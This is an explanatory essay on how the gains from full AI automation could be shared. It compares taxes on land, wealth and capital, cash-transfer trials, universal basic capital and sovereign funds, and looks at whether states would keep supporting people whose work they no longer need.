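Economists have long favoured taxing land, since a landlord cannot produce less of it or take it to another country. Higher rents are also the most likely reason a universal income would be inadequate, and a land tax would recover part of what tenants lose to them. But a government cannot take more than the land earns. Trammell and Patel put the income from all natural resources at no more than 5% of total income. In the ten-person economy that is 150, or 15 per person, a third of what the nine need. The share is much higher if it includes city land, which is valuable because people want to live near each other. It could also rise greatly once robot factories and solar panels start to fill the available space, though Trammell and Patel think this may take a long time.

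The main difference between a yearly wealth tax and a tax on capital income is that a wealth tax takes a smaller share of investment income as returns rise. A 2% wealth tax takes 40% of the income from an investment that earns 5%, but only 2% of the income from one that earns 100%. If automation makes returns very high, a wealth tax that seems heavy today would take little of that income unless legislators kept raising the rate.

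Trammell and Patel especially favor taxing inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend but died before using, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. The tax would raise much less if life extension made deaths rare.

### Where the capital would go

The taxes that reach most of the surplus are also the easiest for owners to escape, because investors care much less about where their factories are than about where they live. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax capital more lightly than wages, and they expect automation to make the problem worse.

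The higher the return on capital, the faster it can shift away from a country that taxes it. Owners rarely ship a factory abroad, but they can build the next one somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes around a decade before the lower-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. If capital earns 100%, it takes less than a year. The shift is faster still if machines wear out or become obsolete quickly. Factories without workers can also go almost anywhere, including places with no educated population, and eventually to the open sea or into space, where no government has a right to tax them.

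This is why Trammell and Patel want the tax to be worldwide. Governments have sometimes acted successfully against tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on their American payments unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But today's tax havens have small economies because they have few people. If capital alone could produce growth, the country with the lowest taxes might end up with a larger economy than all the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel admit that a lasting agreement is unlikely, but suggest that AI might help by detecting cheating and making threats of punishment more credible.

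Without such an agreement, a single country can still tax land, which can't be moved, and sales to its own residents, most of whom stay. These taxes can't easily reach the income that owners reinvest abroad, which would become the larger part of what they earn if Trammell and Patel are right about saving.

#### Who would bear a tax on capital

Albrecht objects that worldwide coordination would not solve the problem, because owners who have nowhere to move their capital can still decide not to build any more of it. Suppose savers insist on 4% after tax. With a tax of 50%, investments must earn 8% before tax, so nobody builds the machines that would have earned 5% or 6%. With fewer machines, workers produce less and their wages fall. In the long run, savers still get their 4% and workers bear the tax. Albrecht adds that investment responds more strongly to the tax when machines are easier to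 build and replace, and that Trammell and Patel's forecast of inequality depends on this being easy.

How much this matters depends on how far automation has gone. Before automation in the ten-person economy, a 30% tax on the owner's 400 gives everybody 12. If the tax also lowers wages by a fifth, from 60 to 48, the other nine gain nothing. After automation, the same rate gives each of them 85.5, and their wages are only 15. Even if the tax wiped out their wages, capital income would have to fall from 2,850 to below 500 before they were worse off than with no tax. Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades before labour's share gets close to zero, when the objection is a good one, but it is a weak objection to taxing capital once hardly anyone lives on wages.

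By then, slower growth is the more serious drawback. Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does now, because growth would come from reinvestment instead of new labour-saving technology. Suppose the owner reinvests everything left after tax, and capital would grow at 18% a year without any tax. With the 16% tax it grows at about 15%, and with the 30% tax at under 13%. The higher tax pays people almost twice as much at first, but after nearly 30 years the lower one pays more. Someone with no other income would have good reason to prefer the higher tax.

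### Does an equal payment reduce inequality?

Growiec and colleagues say that a universal income by itself does not change inequality, because adding the same amount to every income leaves the variance of incomes unchanged. They mention in a footnote that the Gini coefficient changes slightly. The ten-person economy after automation shows what their argument leaves out.

| Payment | Each of the nine | The owner | Gap | Gini |
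|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2,865 | 2,850 | 0.86 |
| 45 each, with money from outside | 60 | 2,910 | 2,850 | 0.74 |
| 45 each, from a 16% tax on capital income | 60 | 2,460 | 2,400 | 0.72 |
| 15 each, from a 100% tax on wages | 15 | 2,865 | 2,850 | 0.86 |

The claim of neutrality is true only for absolute differences. Money from outside doesn't change the gap between the owner and the others, so the ordinary variance stays the same. But the owner used to have 191 times as much as anyone else and now has 48.5 times as much, and the Gini coefficient falls by more than "slightly". The measure of inequality in Growiec and colleagues' equations also falls, by about a quarter, because they divide every income by the average before calculating the variance, and the payment raises the average.

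They are right that the source of the money matters. A tax on wages would achieve nothing here, since everyone would pay 15 and get 15 back. A tax on capital narrows the gap, and at 30% it lowers the Gini coefficient to 0.60. The nine people would probably care most about the first column, which shows whether they have 15 or 60, whatever happens to the owner.

### Keeping up with growth

A fixed payment that is generous in its first year can become trivial relative to average income as the economy grows. If output grew at 18% a year, average income in the ten-person economy would rise from 300 to more than 8,000 in 20 years, and a fixed payment of 45 would fall from 15% of the average to about 0.5%. Growiec and colleagues therefore want the law to link the payment to output or capital.

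Linking the payment to consumer prices, as many governments do with pensions, would be enough if people only wanted to keep buying the same goods, but it would not help them compete for housing with owners whose incomes grow at 18%. Linking it to output would let it keep pace with average income. Linking it to capital income would raise it faster while capital's share is still growing, but the two rules give nearly the same result once that share is close to 100%. Profits swing more than output, so a payment tied to them would need a minimum or a reserve fund for bad years, because people without wages could not work more to make up the difference.

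Growiec and colleagues point out that owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a universal income that grows more slowly than their profits. This relative cut would be easy to make because nobody's payment would shrink. Growiec and colleagues prefer to give people a share of the capital, which grows with the economy without a yearly decision.

### What the cash trials can tell

No country has a permanent universal income, but governments and charities have tested regular cash payments. According to Growiec and colleagues' summary of the results, the payments improved wellbeing and financial security with little reduction in work.

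OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation that Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials of basic income. For three years it gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to 2,000 others for comparison. The $1,000 group worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. They reported less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these differences then disappeared.

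In 2017 and 2018 Finland's social insurance agency paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people and let them keep the money if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than other unemployed people. The government had meanwhile introduced stricter rules for people on ordinary benefits, so the payment may not have been the only cause. Recipients also said they were more satisfied with their lives, although fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

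The charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in whole villages in rural Kenya. In 44 villages, adults receive about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. In another 80, they received the same daily amount for two years, and in 71 they got about $500 at once, while 100 villages received nothing. After about two years, people in the paid villages were working as much as before, but more of them worked for themselves and fewer for an employer. Those who received regular payments reported better mental health than those who received a lump sum.

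All three trials are good evidence that poor people do not stop working when they receive a modest income. They provide little evidence about a national scheme, mainly because nobody in Texas or the Kenyan villages paid higher taxes to fund the payments, and no investor moved a factory to avoid such taxes. In this respect, each trial resembles the second row of the table above. OpenResearch paid $1,000 a month, the same amount as in Nayebi's model. Those payments cost $12 million a year for 1,000 people and would cost more than $3 trillion a year for every American adult.

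The American and Finnish trials were also too small to affect prices. A thousand people spread over two states cannot push up rents, but payments to a whole country might, because the amount of land would stay the same. The Kenyan trial is a better test of this because entire villages received the money, though they could spend it on goods from villages that had not. Most of the participants also knew that the payments would end, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs.

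The trials are most informative about whether people work less when they have another income. This question is central for a government that wants to introduce a universal income now, because it needs people's work to produce output and their taxes to fund the payment. Under full automation, it would need neither. The people who might respond badly to the scheme would then be the owners of capital, and none of these trials tested their behaviour.

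## Cash payments or a share of ownership

A tax-funded universal income leaves the machines with their owners, and the state has to tax those owners every year. The main alternative is to give people part ownership of the machines. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives every person assets that earn an income, such as shares. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for services or for dividends to citizens.

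Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare this choice to the older argument over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. Some proposals resemble food stamps, such as universal basic services, which would provide necessities like health care, housing and food for free. But in most of the debate about an automated economy, the good in question is control over capital.

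### How much control each scheme gives

Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control over capital they give ordinary people. The proposal that gives the most control is UBC with "kill switches", where each citizen owns particular equipment and has a device that can direct, shut down or destroy it. For the three schemes in the middle of the ranking, they discuss what happens when a company moves. The other entries in the table follow from how each scheme works.

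| Scheme | Who holds the asset | Who can stop the payment | If the company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donors | The donors | They may go on giving, but nobody can make them |
| UBI | Private owners | The legislature | The state may lose the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The government, or the company if it pays no dividends | The fund keeps its dividends and votes |
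| UBC | Each citizen | The company, but only for all holders of the same shares | Citizens keep their dividends and votes |
| UBC with kill switches | Each citizen | The company, at the risk of a shutdown | The switches still work on machines that have them |

Under a UBI, citizens influence companies only by voting for lawmakers, who can tax and regulate business inside their own borders. Owning shares would give citizens rights that also apply abroad. But a share in an old company gives no claim on a new one, so if investors set up their next robot factory as a separate company abroad, neither the fund nor the citizens would own any of it.

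Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the order of the schemes is also debatable. A democratic state that actively used a large block of votes might give its citizens more influence than they would have as millions of separate shareholders. One vote among 250 million would almost never change the result, so few shareholders would bother to study the company.

Trammell and Ho offer the kill switch mainly to illustrate the most extreme form of direct control, and they warn of immense risks in fitting critical infrastructure with ways to destroy it. The switch would work somewhat like a strike, with people withdrawing machines instead of labour. A switch that controlled a tiny fraction of the machines would threaten nobody unless millions of people acted together, but with one that controlled a power station, a single angry or bribed citizen could black out a city.

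### Why not let people buy their own shares?

People who receive a UBI could use it to buy capital, such as bonds, non-voting shares, slightly more expensive voting shares or a family farm. They could also buy no capital and trust that the next payment will arrive. Trammell and Ho think the advantages of this freedom are obvious, but they give three reasons why a state might distribute capital instead.

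People may save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they grew up when they could always go back to work and rely on the state to look after them. Concentrated ownership may also harm everyone else. In a world of self-replicating drones, the richest people could turn their wealth into political power, so widespread ownership might protect even those who own nothing, much as the American Founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect gun owners' neighbours from an oppressive state. A state may also invest more cheaply than individuals. A large fund can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers, and it can vote its shares on behalf of all citizens at once.

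The possible harm to others is the hardest of these to solve with more cash. Someone who buys a voting share pays the whole cost, but most of the protection goes to other people, so everyone has a reason to let their neighbours buy instead. Poor saving decisions matter less if the payment is secure. But the case for choice depends on people having money left to invest. In the ten-person economy, a payment of 45 only restores people's income from before automation, so they would have to cut their living standards to buy any shares.

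### Inequality under shared ownership

Growiec and colleagues conclude that UBC is the only policy in their survey that directly reduces inequality in what people own. In their model, where AI software's own share of income has fallen to almost nothing, inequality of ownership is

π² · V(capital) + (1 − π)² · V(skill) + 2π(1 − π) · C,

where π is capital's share of income. V(capital) and V(skill) measure how unevenly people hold capital and the ability to do paid work, and C measures how far the same people have plenty of both. If capital receives 30% of income, V(capital) has a weight of 0.09 and V(skill) a weight of 0.49. Under full automation π approaches 1, so V(capital) has a weight of 1 and the other terms vanish. UBC lowers V(capital), while a tax leaves it unchanged.

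The two policies can give people the same income. Suppose the ten-person state takes 30% of the capital from the owner and gives 3% to each person. Each then receives 85.5 a year, the same as from the 30% tax. Growiec and colleagues also find that a UBI funded by a capital tax distributes income just as UBC does, provided the law links the UBI to capital income. However, they expect owners to behave differently under the two policies, though they call this speculative. Owners who face a tax every year have a continuing reason to resist it.

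#### Why people must not sell their shares

Growiec and colleagues add that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate UBC shares, because otherwise the policy would stop reducing inequality. They don't work this out, but the example shows why. If capital earns 18% a year, a holding that pays 85.5 a year is worth 475. Someone with debts could sell it for 475, spend the money within a few years and then have only the wage of 15. The sale itself makes nobody poorer, since the cash is worth as much as the shares. Inequality rises when the seller has spent the cash and the buyer still has the shares, and the most likely buyer is the person who already owns the rest. The ban would have to cover loans too, or people could sign away their future dividends to a lender. Trammell and Ho mention a similar restriction for a UBI, modelled on the American rule against borrowing against social security.

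In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the economist John Roemer built such a ban into a plan for a market economy without a capitalist class. Each adult would receive the same number of coupons, and only coupons could buy shares in companies, usually through mutual funds. People could exchange one holding for another and would receive the profits in money, but they could not turn the coupons into cash, and the coupons would return to the state when they died. Poor people therefore could not sell their shares to rich people, and nobody could inherit a fortune in shares. Growiec and colleagues see a close resemblance to today's UBC proposals, although Roemer was writing about an economy that ran on human work.

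#### Whether the shares keep pace with growth

Growiec and colleagues argue that UBC keeps pace with growth by itself. This is true if citizens always own the same fraction of all capital, but a fixed holding of shares does not guarantee that. Suppose that the nine people without other capital spend their dividends, while the owner reinvests everything at 18%. The nine start with 27% of the capital. After 20 years they have about 1.3%, and each still receives 85.5 a year, so UBC has become the fixed payment it was supposed to improve on. A ban on selling shares would not prevent this. If the companies kept their profits and reinvested them, the nine people's holdings would grow as fast as the owner's, but they would have no dividends to live on, and the ban would stop them from selling shares.

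The state could transfer more shares each year, as Altman's 2021 plan would have done with 2.5% of company value. On the same assumptions, the nine would end up with between 12% and 15% of the capital and would keep it. But this would be a wealth tax that companies pay in shares, and owners would have the usual reasons to avoid it. It is therefore hard to see how UBC could both keep up with owners who reinvest nearly everything and spare the state a yearly conflict with them. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe would make avoidance harder by basing each company's contribution on its sales in the country instead of its location.

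### Ownership as insurance

Korinek and Lockwood favour early share ownership for a different reason. In tax theory, the least harmful tax on capital is a one-time tax that nobody expected, because owners can no longer respond by investing less. In practice, investors would fear that a government that imposed such a tax once would do it again. Korinek and Lockwood suggest a state could achieve much the same result by acquiring shares in AI companies, or spreading them among the population, before the large gains arrive. They call this "predistribution", because it changes who owns the source of the income instead of redistributing the income later.

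It also works as insurance. A state that lives on taxing wages loses revenue in exactly the situation where its citizens lose their wages, and shares would probably pay most in that situation. If AI development stalls, the shares will earn little, but people will still have their jobs and the state will still have its taxes. Nobody needs to know in advance which will happen. (Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. According to Korinek and Lockwood, the company had no input into the analysis.)

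A government that buys shares on the market pays for the profits investors already expect, so it gains only if AI earns its owners more than that. Buying can still be worthwhile as insurance, but a small holding will not finance a universal income. If the government takes the shares without paying, the existing owners bear the cost, and future investment depends on whether they believe the government will take more.

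### From cash to computing power

Altman has moved from cash towards ownership, although his 2021 plan already included shares. The trial he helped to fund tested only cash. Before its results came out, he described an alternative on the All-In podcast, which he called "universal basic compute", TechSpot reported. Everyone would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", meaning computing power for a future OpenAI model. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* adds that people could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

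In a later interview with the podcaster Theo Von, Altman asked for "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates" and "universal extreme wealth for everybody", as quoted in Rajan's *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (2026). On 30 April 2026, he told the chief executive of The Atlantic that he believed in a universal basic income less strongly than before, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted in Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

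People who own some computing power can decide what the machines work on, which small shareholders cannot do. But most would have to sell it to pay for what they need, and the price will fall as hardware becomes cheaper. They would also depend on the company that runs the data centre. Altman's phrase could mean a right to a fixed fraction of all computing hardware or a right to use one particular model. The first could be very valuable, because in Growiec and colleagues' model, income under full automation goes to hardware and not to software. The second would probably lose its value once better models came out.

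Reselling a slice of computing power need not lead to the concentration that Growiec and colleagues fear. A law could let people sell this year's computing power, which is like spending a dividend, but forbid them to sell their right to future years' power.

Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies, and wants legislation and progressive taxes instead. Rajan considers existing ideas, such as Musk's promise of SpaceX shares for every child, far too small to make anyone wealthy. He also argues that a programme would need to pay in every year, because the people who most need money will probably spend it. Neither objection rules out a large public scheme that pays in shares, but such a scheme would need the same taxes and political support as a large cash payment.

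### What a share in an AI company controls

Whether shares give people any control depends on the company's charter. They can give very little, as in Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock in its charter. The public could buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes. A single Class F share, owned by a company of the seven co-founders, carries the other 50.1%. The Class F share has no claim on profits, and new shares cannot dilute it. It lapses once that company has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days. In its filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will usually not affect the result of a shareholder vote.

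That vote fills only three of the seven seats on the board. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the other four belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees choose their own successors. The public cannot overrule the trust, though the founders and employees together can, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Knight quotes Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, on a sovereign wealth fund that would own half of all AI shares and pay yearly dividends to every citizen. If such a fund bought half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about a quarter of the general vote and could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, in Class N shares that normally have no vote. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, have contractual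 rights that their shares do not give them, such as conditions on when the company can draw on their financing. Citizens with Class N shares would not have such contracts, though Zinner has no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

A share without a useful vote can still be a fairly dependable source of income. The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which have the same claim on profits as everyone else's, so they cannot cut the public's dividends without cutting their own. Such shares may even help the company resist investors who care only about profit. But they do not limit the political power of the people who control the machines, and limiting that power was the strongest reason for giving people capital instead of cash.

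Anthropic is one of many companies with more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had this structure, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. A law on UBC could require companies to give citizens full voting shares, but it would have to override charters that founders wrote to keep control.

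### Relying on the owners' generosity

Anthropic's founders have also each promised to give away 80% of their equity. The Class F share carries the controlling vote, so they can give the equity away and still run the company, which removes a common reason not to give. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' stock at about $99 billion in October. Less than a month later, the pledge alone was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Its value rises and falls with the share price, as Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

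The pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to the filing, and their timing, amounts and recipients are still open (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). The founders made the promise when they started the company, long before the shares were worth this much. They may well keep it, but no recipient could sue if they did not.

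The sum is enormous by the standards of charity, enough to cover the yearly American food shortfall, as estimated by Feeding America, for a little over three years. Divided among 250 million American adults, it would give each a single payment of $448, whereas Altman's 2021 plan would pay each adult $13,500 every year.

Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions "direct distributions to specific populations" as one possible use, and the effects of AI on workers as one problem the fund could address. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), citing the filing, explains that the company's board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by half and stays there. The shares are already in the fund, so this money is more certain than the founders' pledges.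 But Anthropic owns the fund outright, and until the board adopts rules for it, the board decides who gets what and the fund may sell its shares. Including the fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good. At the listing price, those shares are worth about $300 billion, which would again cover only a single payment, of about $1,200 to each American adult.

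Trammell and Ho describe one way generosity could last. Owners of robots need each other's cooperation, and they might cooperate only with those who make yearly payments to the rest of the population. Each owner would then keep paying for fear of losing business partners. A sudden shock or a new agreement among the rich could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. The Anthropic founders' pledge is even less secure, since a founder who broke it would mainly risk their reputation. The founders could make it binding by transferring the shares irrevocably to an independent foundation. The recipients would then depend on the foundation's trustees instead of the founders.

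## Why a state would provide for people whose work it does not need

Every scheme for sharing the gains from AI needs a state with a lasting reason to look after people whose work it no longer needs. The law is supposed to make a tax or a public fund more dependable than a founder's pledge, but a legislature can repeal a tax, and a government can empty a fund or stop protecting small shareholders. Several writers on AI think full automation would remove the reasons states have had until now for looking after their people.

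### The argument from bargaining power

Bargaining power is a group's ability to get better terms by withholding something others need or by threatening them. Workers have had it until now because owners needed them to run their machines. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their kindness. The essay describes a scenario in which 10,000 people own all the AI and robots. They could trade among themselves in whatever their machines made and leave everybody else to manage alone. On this view, people living on a fund like the one Altman proposed in 2021 would be relying on the owners' kindness.

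Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument to states. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can help keep a government in power or remove it. A state that taxes its people's work has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts, because these make the work more valuable. If the state were funded by taxes on AI companies instead, it would no longer have that reason. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse".

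Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. States came to provide for ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Full automation ends that need.
3. People whom nobody needs cannot usefully strike, and they cannot revolt successfully against automated police and armies.
4. Nothing else gives a state a strong and lasting reason to provide for them.
5. So whatever they receive depends on the goodwill of those in power.

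If machines can do every valuable task, including soldiering, a state no longer needs people's work or military service, more or less by definition. The claims about history, resistance and the lack of any other reason to provide for people are all open to dispute.

Drago and Laine accept that great abundance could leave people alive and comfortable even after they had lost their power. In a fast-growing economy, a fixed payment soon costs almost nothing, so a ruler would need very little goodwill to keep paying it. But the ruler would also lose nothing by stopping, which is why Drago and Laine distrust any long-term arrangement in which people have no power, however comfortable it is at the start.

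### Why elites shared power in the past

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their account, money alone could not prevent a revolution, because a payment this year does not guarantee another later. The vote comes much closer to a guarantee, since it lets people decide future taxes themselves.

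Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ordinary people can credibly threaten a revolution in only one year out of ten, and that a revolution would be worth 20 a year to each of them. If the elite offered each person 50 in the dangerous year, everyone would know that the payments would stop once the danger had passed. The offer would therefore be worth only 5 a year on average, and people would do better to revolt. If the elite gave them the vote, they could secure 20 or more every year. If the threat returned in five years out of ten, the same payments would average 25 a year, and the elite could keep the vote to themselves.

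In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, the economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries rather than by unrest at home, because people may protest when they expect a reform. They found strong support for the theory, and some evidence that war also led to wider voting rights, as one would expect if states rewarded the people they needed as soldiers. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. It also quotes the objection that many large demonstrations brought no obvious reform.

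This evidence supports the idea that the elite gave people nothing until they had power over it. But in the theory, that power comes more from what people could destroy than from what they could produce. If so, automating police and armies matters more than automating offices, and the two may happen at different times.

The theory can also give people without work some hope, because the vote was meant to outlast the threat that produced it, though nobody knows whether it would do so forever. Abolishing elections in 1900 risked renewed unrest, but it might carry very little risk for an elite with a loyal robot army. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, believes that rich countries built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. He expects that elites who no longer depended on the population would have a reason to undo public education and similar reforms,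 and no reason to support a universal income. He calls this a "tail risk", an outcome that may be unlikely but would be catastrophic.

#### Weapons and competition between states

Drago and Laine take an ancient example from a 2024 study by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, so armies of foot soldiers replaced the charioteers, and inequality fell. Automated weapons could have either effect. Cheap drones that anyone can build would spread military power as iron did, while an army that depends on a few enormous data centres would concentrate it as bronze did.

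Drago and Laine also fear that a country which taxed AI companies to pay for a universal income would fall behind countries which did not. How far it fell behind would depend on whether the payment was fixed or grew with the economy. Suppose two countries like the ten-person economy reinvest all their capital income at 18%, but one first pays each person 45 a year out of it. If the payment stays at 45, that country's capital income is 15% lower than its rival's after 20 years, or only about a year behind. If it instead keeps paying out the same share of capital income, 16%, its capital income is almost 40% lower after 20 years, and the gap keeps widening. Competition between states would therefore threaten a generous income that grows with the economy much more than a fixed, basic one.

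### Force and formal power

Borretti points out in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that medieval peasants grew all the food but could not coordinate to use the power this gave them, because they were poor, illiterate and scattered. People in industrial societies can coordinate because they are educated and live close together. After full automation, people could still organise easily, but refusing to work would give them no power because their work would not be needed.

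Revolt might be hopeless too, since robots would not hold their fire out of sympathy for a crowd. In the discussion of *The benevolence of the butcher*, one reader adds that automation could make it easier to seize power, because a plotter with an AI army would not have to recruit many people in secret and risk one of them informing the authorities.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, disagreed with the essay in the same discussion. He argued that states collect taxes by threatening force, so they do not need companies to be kind, and that in a democracy the voters have formal power over the state. Owners of capital also rely on formal power, since almost all they have is a legal title and the expectation that the police and courts will take their side. AI that reliably did what its designers intended could strengthen formal power, and Christiano saw no reason why this should help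 the owner of a company more than a government that commands the army and can levy taxes. He also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive 60% of income instead of none.

The comparison with owners is a good answer to the claim that people must be useful to be secure, because many shareholders do no work and the law still protects them. The reply in the discussion was that laws and institutions depend on mutual need and would outlast it only for a while, through inertia. Feudal kings kept their titles after industry and firearms had made feudalism obsolete, but most lost their thrones or became figureheads.

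Christiano concedes that the possibility of revolution and the involvement of many people in government and the military are important checks today. Armies will also find it harder to verify an AI product than an ordinary weapon. He concludes that societies would need stronger formal checks to ensure that an army that nominally serves the voters really does. Governments could therefore solve this problem, but they would have to do so before they replaced their soldiers, while people still had some power to insist on it.

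### What oil states can tell us

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource, so it resembles a government that does not depend on its people's work. Researchers have long suspected that such income makes governments worse and keeps people poor, an effect they call the resource curse. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* traces the term to a 1993 publication and describes many puzzles about it as unresolved.

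Drago and Laine contrast the Democratic Republic of Congo with Norway. Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, but an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway is one of the richest countries in the world, and Drago and Laine credit the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil.

This comparison is weak evidence because the two countries differ in too many other ways, including their wars, colonial history and initial wealth. By Drago and Laine's own figures, both governments get roughly a third of their revenue from resources, so dependence on resources cannot explain why one country is rich and the other poor. Unmined minerals also do not yet give a government any income.

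Drago and Laine quote a study by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had the same autocrat for decades afterwards, and both later received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to enrich themselves and a few allies unless they fear for their survival. The researchers find that credible threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies to build welfare states.

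This supports the general claim that people get more when they can threaten their rulers, which suggests that people who can't will get less. Drago and Laine doubt that autocrats with advanced AI would have to make such concessions. AI could detect nearly every threat in advance, armed drones could defeat an uprising, and a ruler who had given in once could go back to repression later.

#### Comparing countries with themselves

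Many studies have found less democracy in countries with more oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that something else about these countries may explain the pattern. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they studied how each country changed over time, with country fixed effects to remove lasting differences between countries, such as history and culture. If oil caused dictatorship, a country should become less democratic, or become democratic more slowly, as its oil income rises. They found no systematic tendency of this kind.

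The causation could also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources. A civil war can close factories and drive away investors while the oil wells keep pumping, leaving oil as most of the remaining economy.

*The Big Oil Change*, by Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross, re-examines Haber and Menaldo's data and models. Andersen and Ross accept that there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced one since about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to hinder democracy only after governments captured this profit for themselves. A result that appears only when researchers divide the period in two deserves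 some suspicion, because they can often find a dividing date that works. But here there is an independent reason to choose the 1970s, since that is when control of the money changed.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the trouble starts when the government depends on the income. This is a problem for every plan to fund a universal income from AI, because state-owned funds and taxes on capital would both make the government depend on such income. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, according to Drago and Laine, who suggest watching this share as a sign of the intelligence curse. This measure would not distinguish a state that successfully taxed AI and paid everyone a generous income from one that had stopped caring about its people. The two differ in who decides how to spend the money.

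Andersen and Ross studied whether oil prevents dictatorships from becoming democracies. The evidence on whether it destroys existing democracies seems more hopeful. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Established democracies could therefore have a good chance of handling AI income well. However, oil has never replaced a country's soldiers and civil servants, and because oil runs out, even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop the rest of the economy.

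### The people whom states already support

Rich countries already support large numbers of people who do not work. Pensioners cannot strike, and few could join a revolt, but governments still pay their pensions. People with severe disabilities receive support even if they have never had a job. These payments are strong evidence that a state can have a reason to provide for people without needing their work.

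There are also reasons to doubt that the same would hold for a whole population without work. Pensioners and disabled people can vote. Many have relatives with jobs, who would otherwise have to support them alone. Most pensioners worked for decades, so others feel they have earned their pensions. The workers who pay for this support expect to grow old and know an accident could disable them, so they are partly insuring themselves.

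People could keep their votes under full automation, but the other reasons to provide for them would weaken. Nobody would have a relative with a job. The first people to lose their work to AI could still point to years of paying taxes, but their grandchildren could not. Insurance would also appeal less to those who paid for it. A nurse can easily imagine needing a disability pension, but the owner of a thousand robots may struggle to imagine needing a universal income, even though some owners will lose their fortunes.

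The bargaining argument has the most trouble explaining why states support people disabled from birth. They may never have worked, and they are too few to decide an election by themselves. Other people support them out of sympathy, or because they have or might have a disabled child. So goodwill has some effect on what states do, at least while the support costs each taxpayer little and most taxpayers can imagine being in the same position.

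Full automation would also strengthen the political position of people without work by making them the majority. Today they are a minority of adults in most rich countries and depend on a working majority agreeing to support them. In the ten-person economy after automation, they would have nine of the ten votes. If votes still decided what happened to the money, they would not need the owner's sympathy.

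### Whose support a ruler needs

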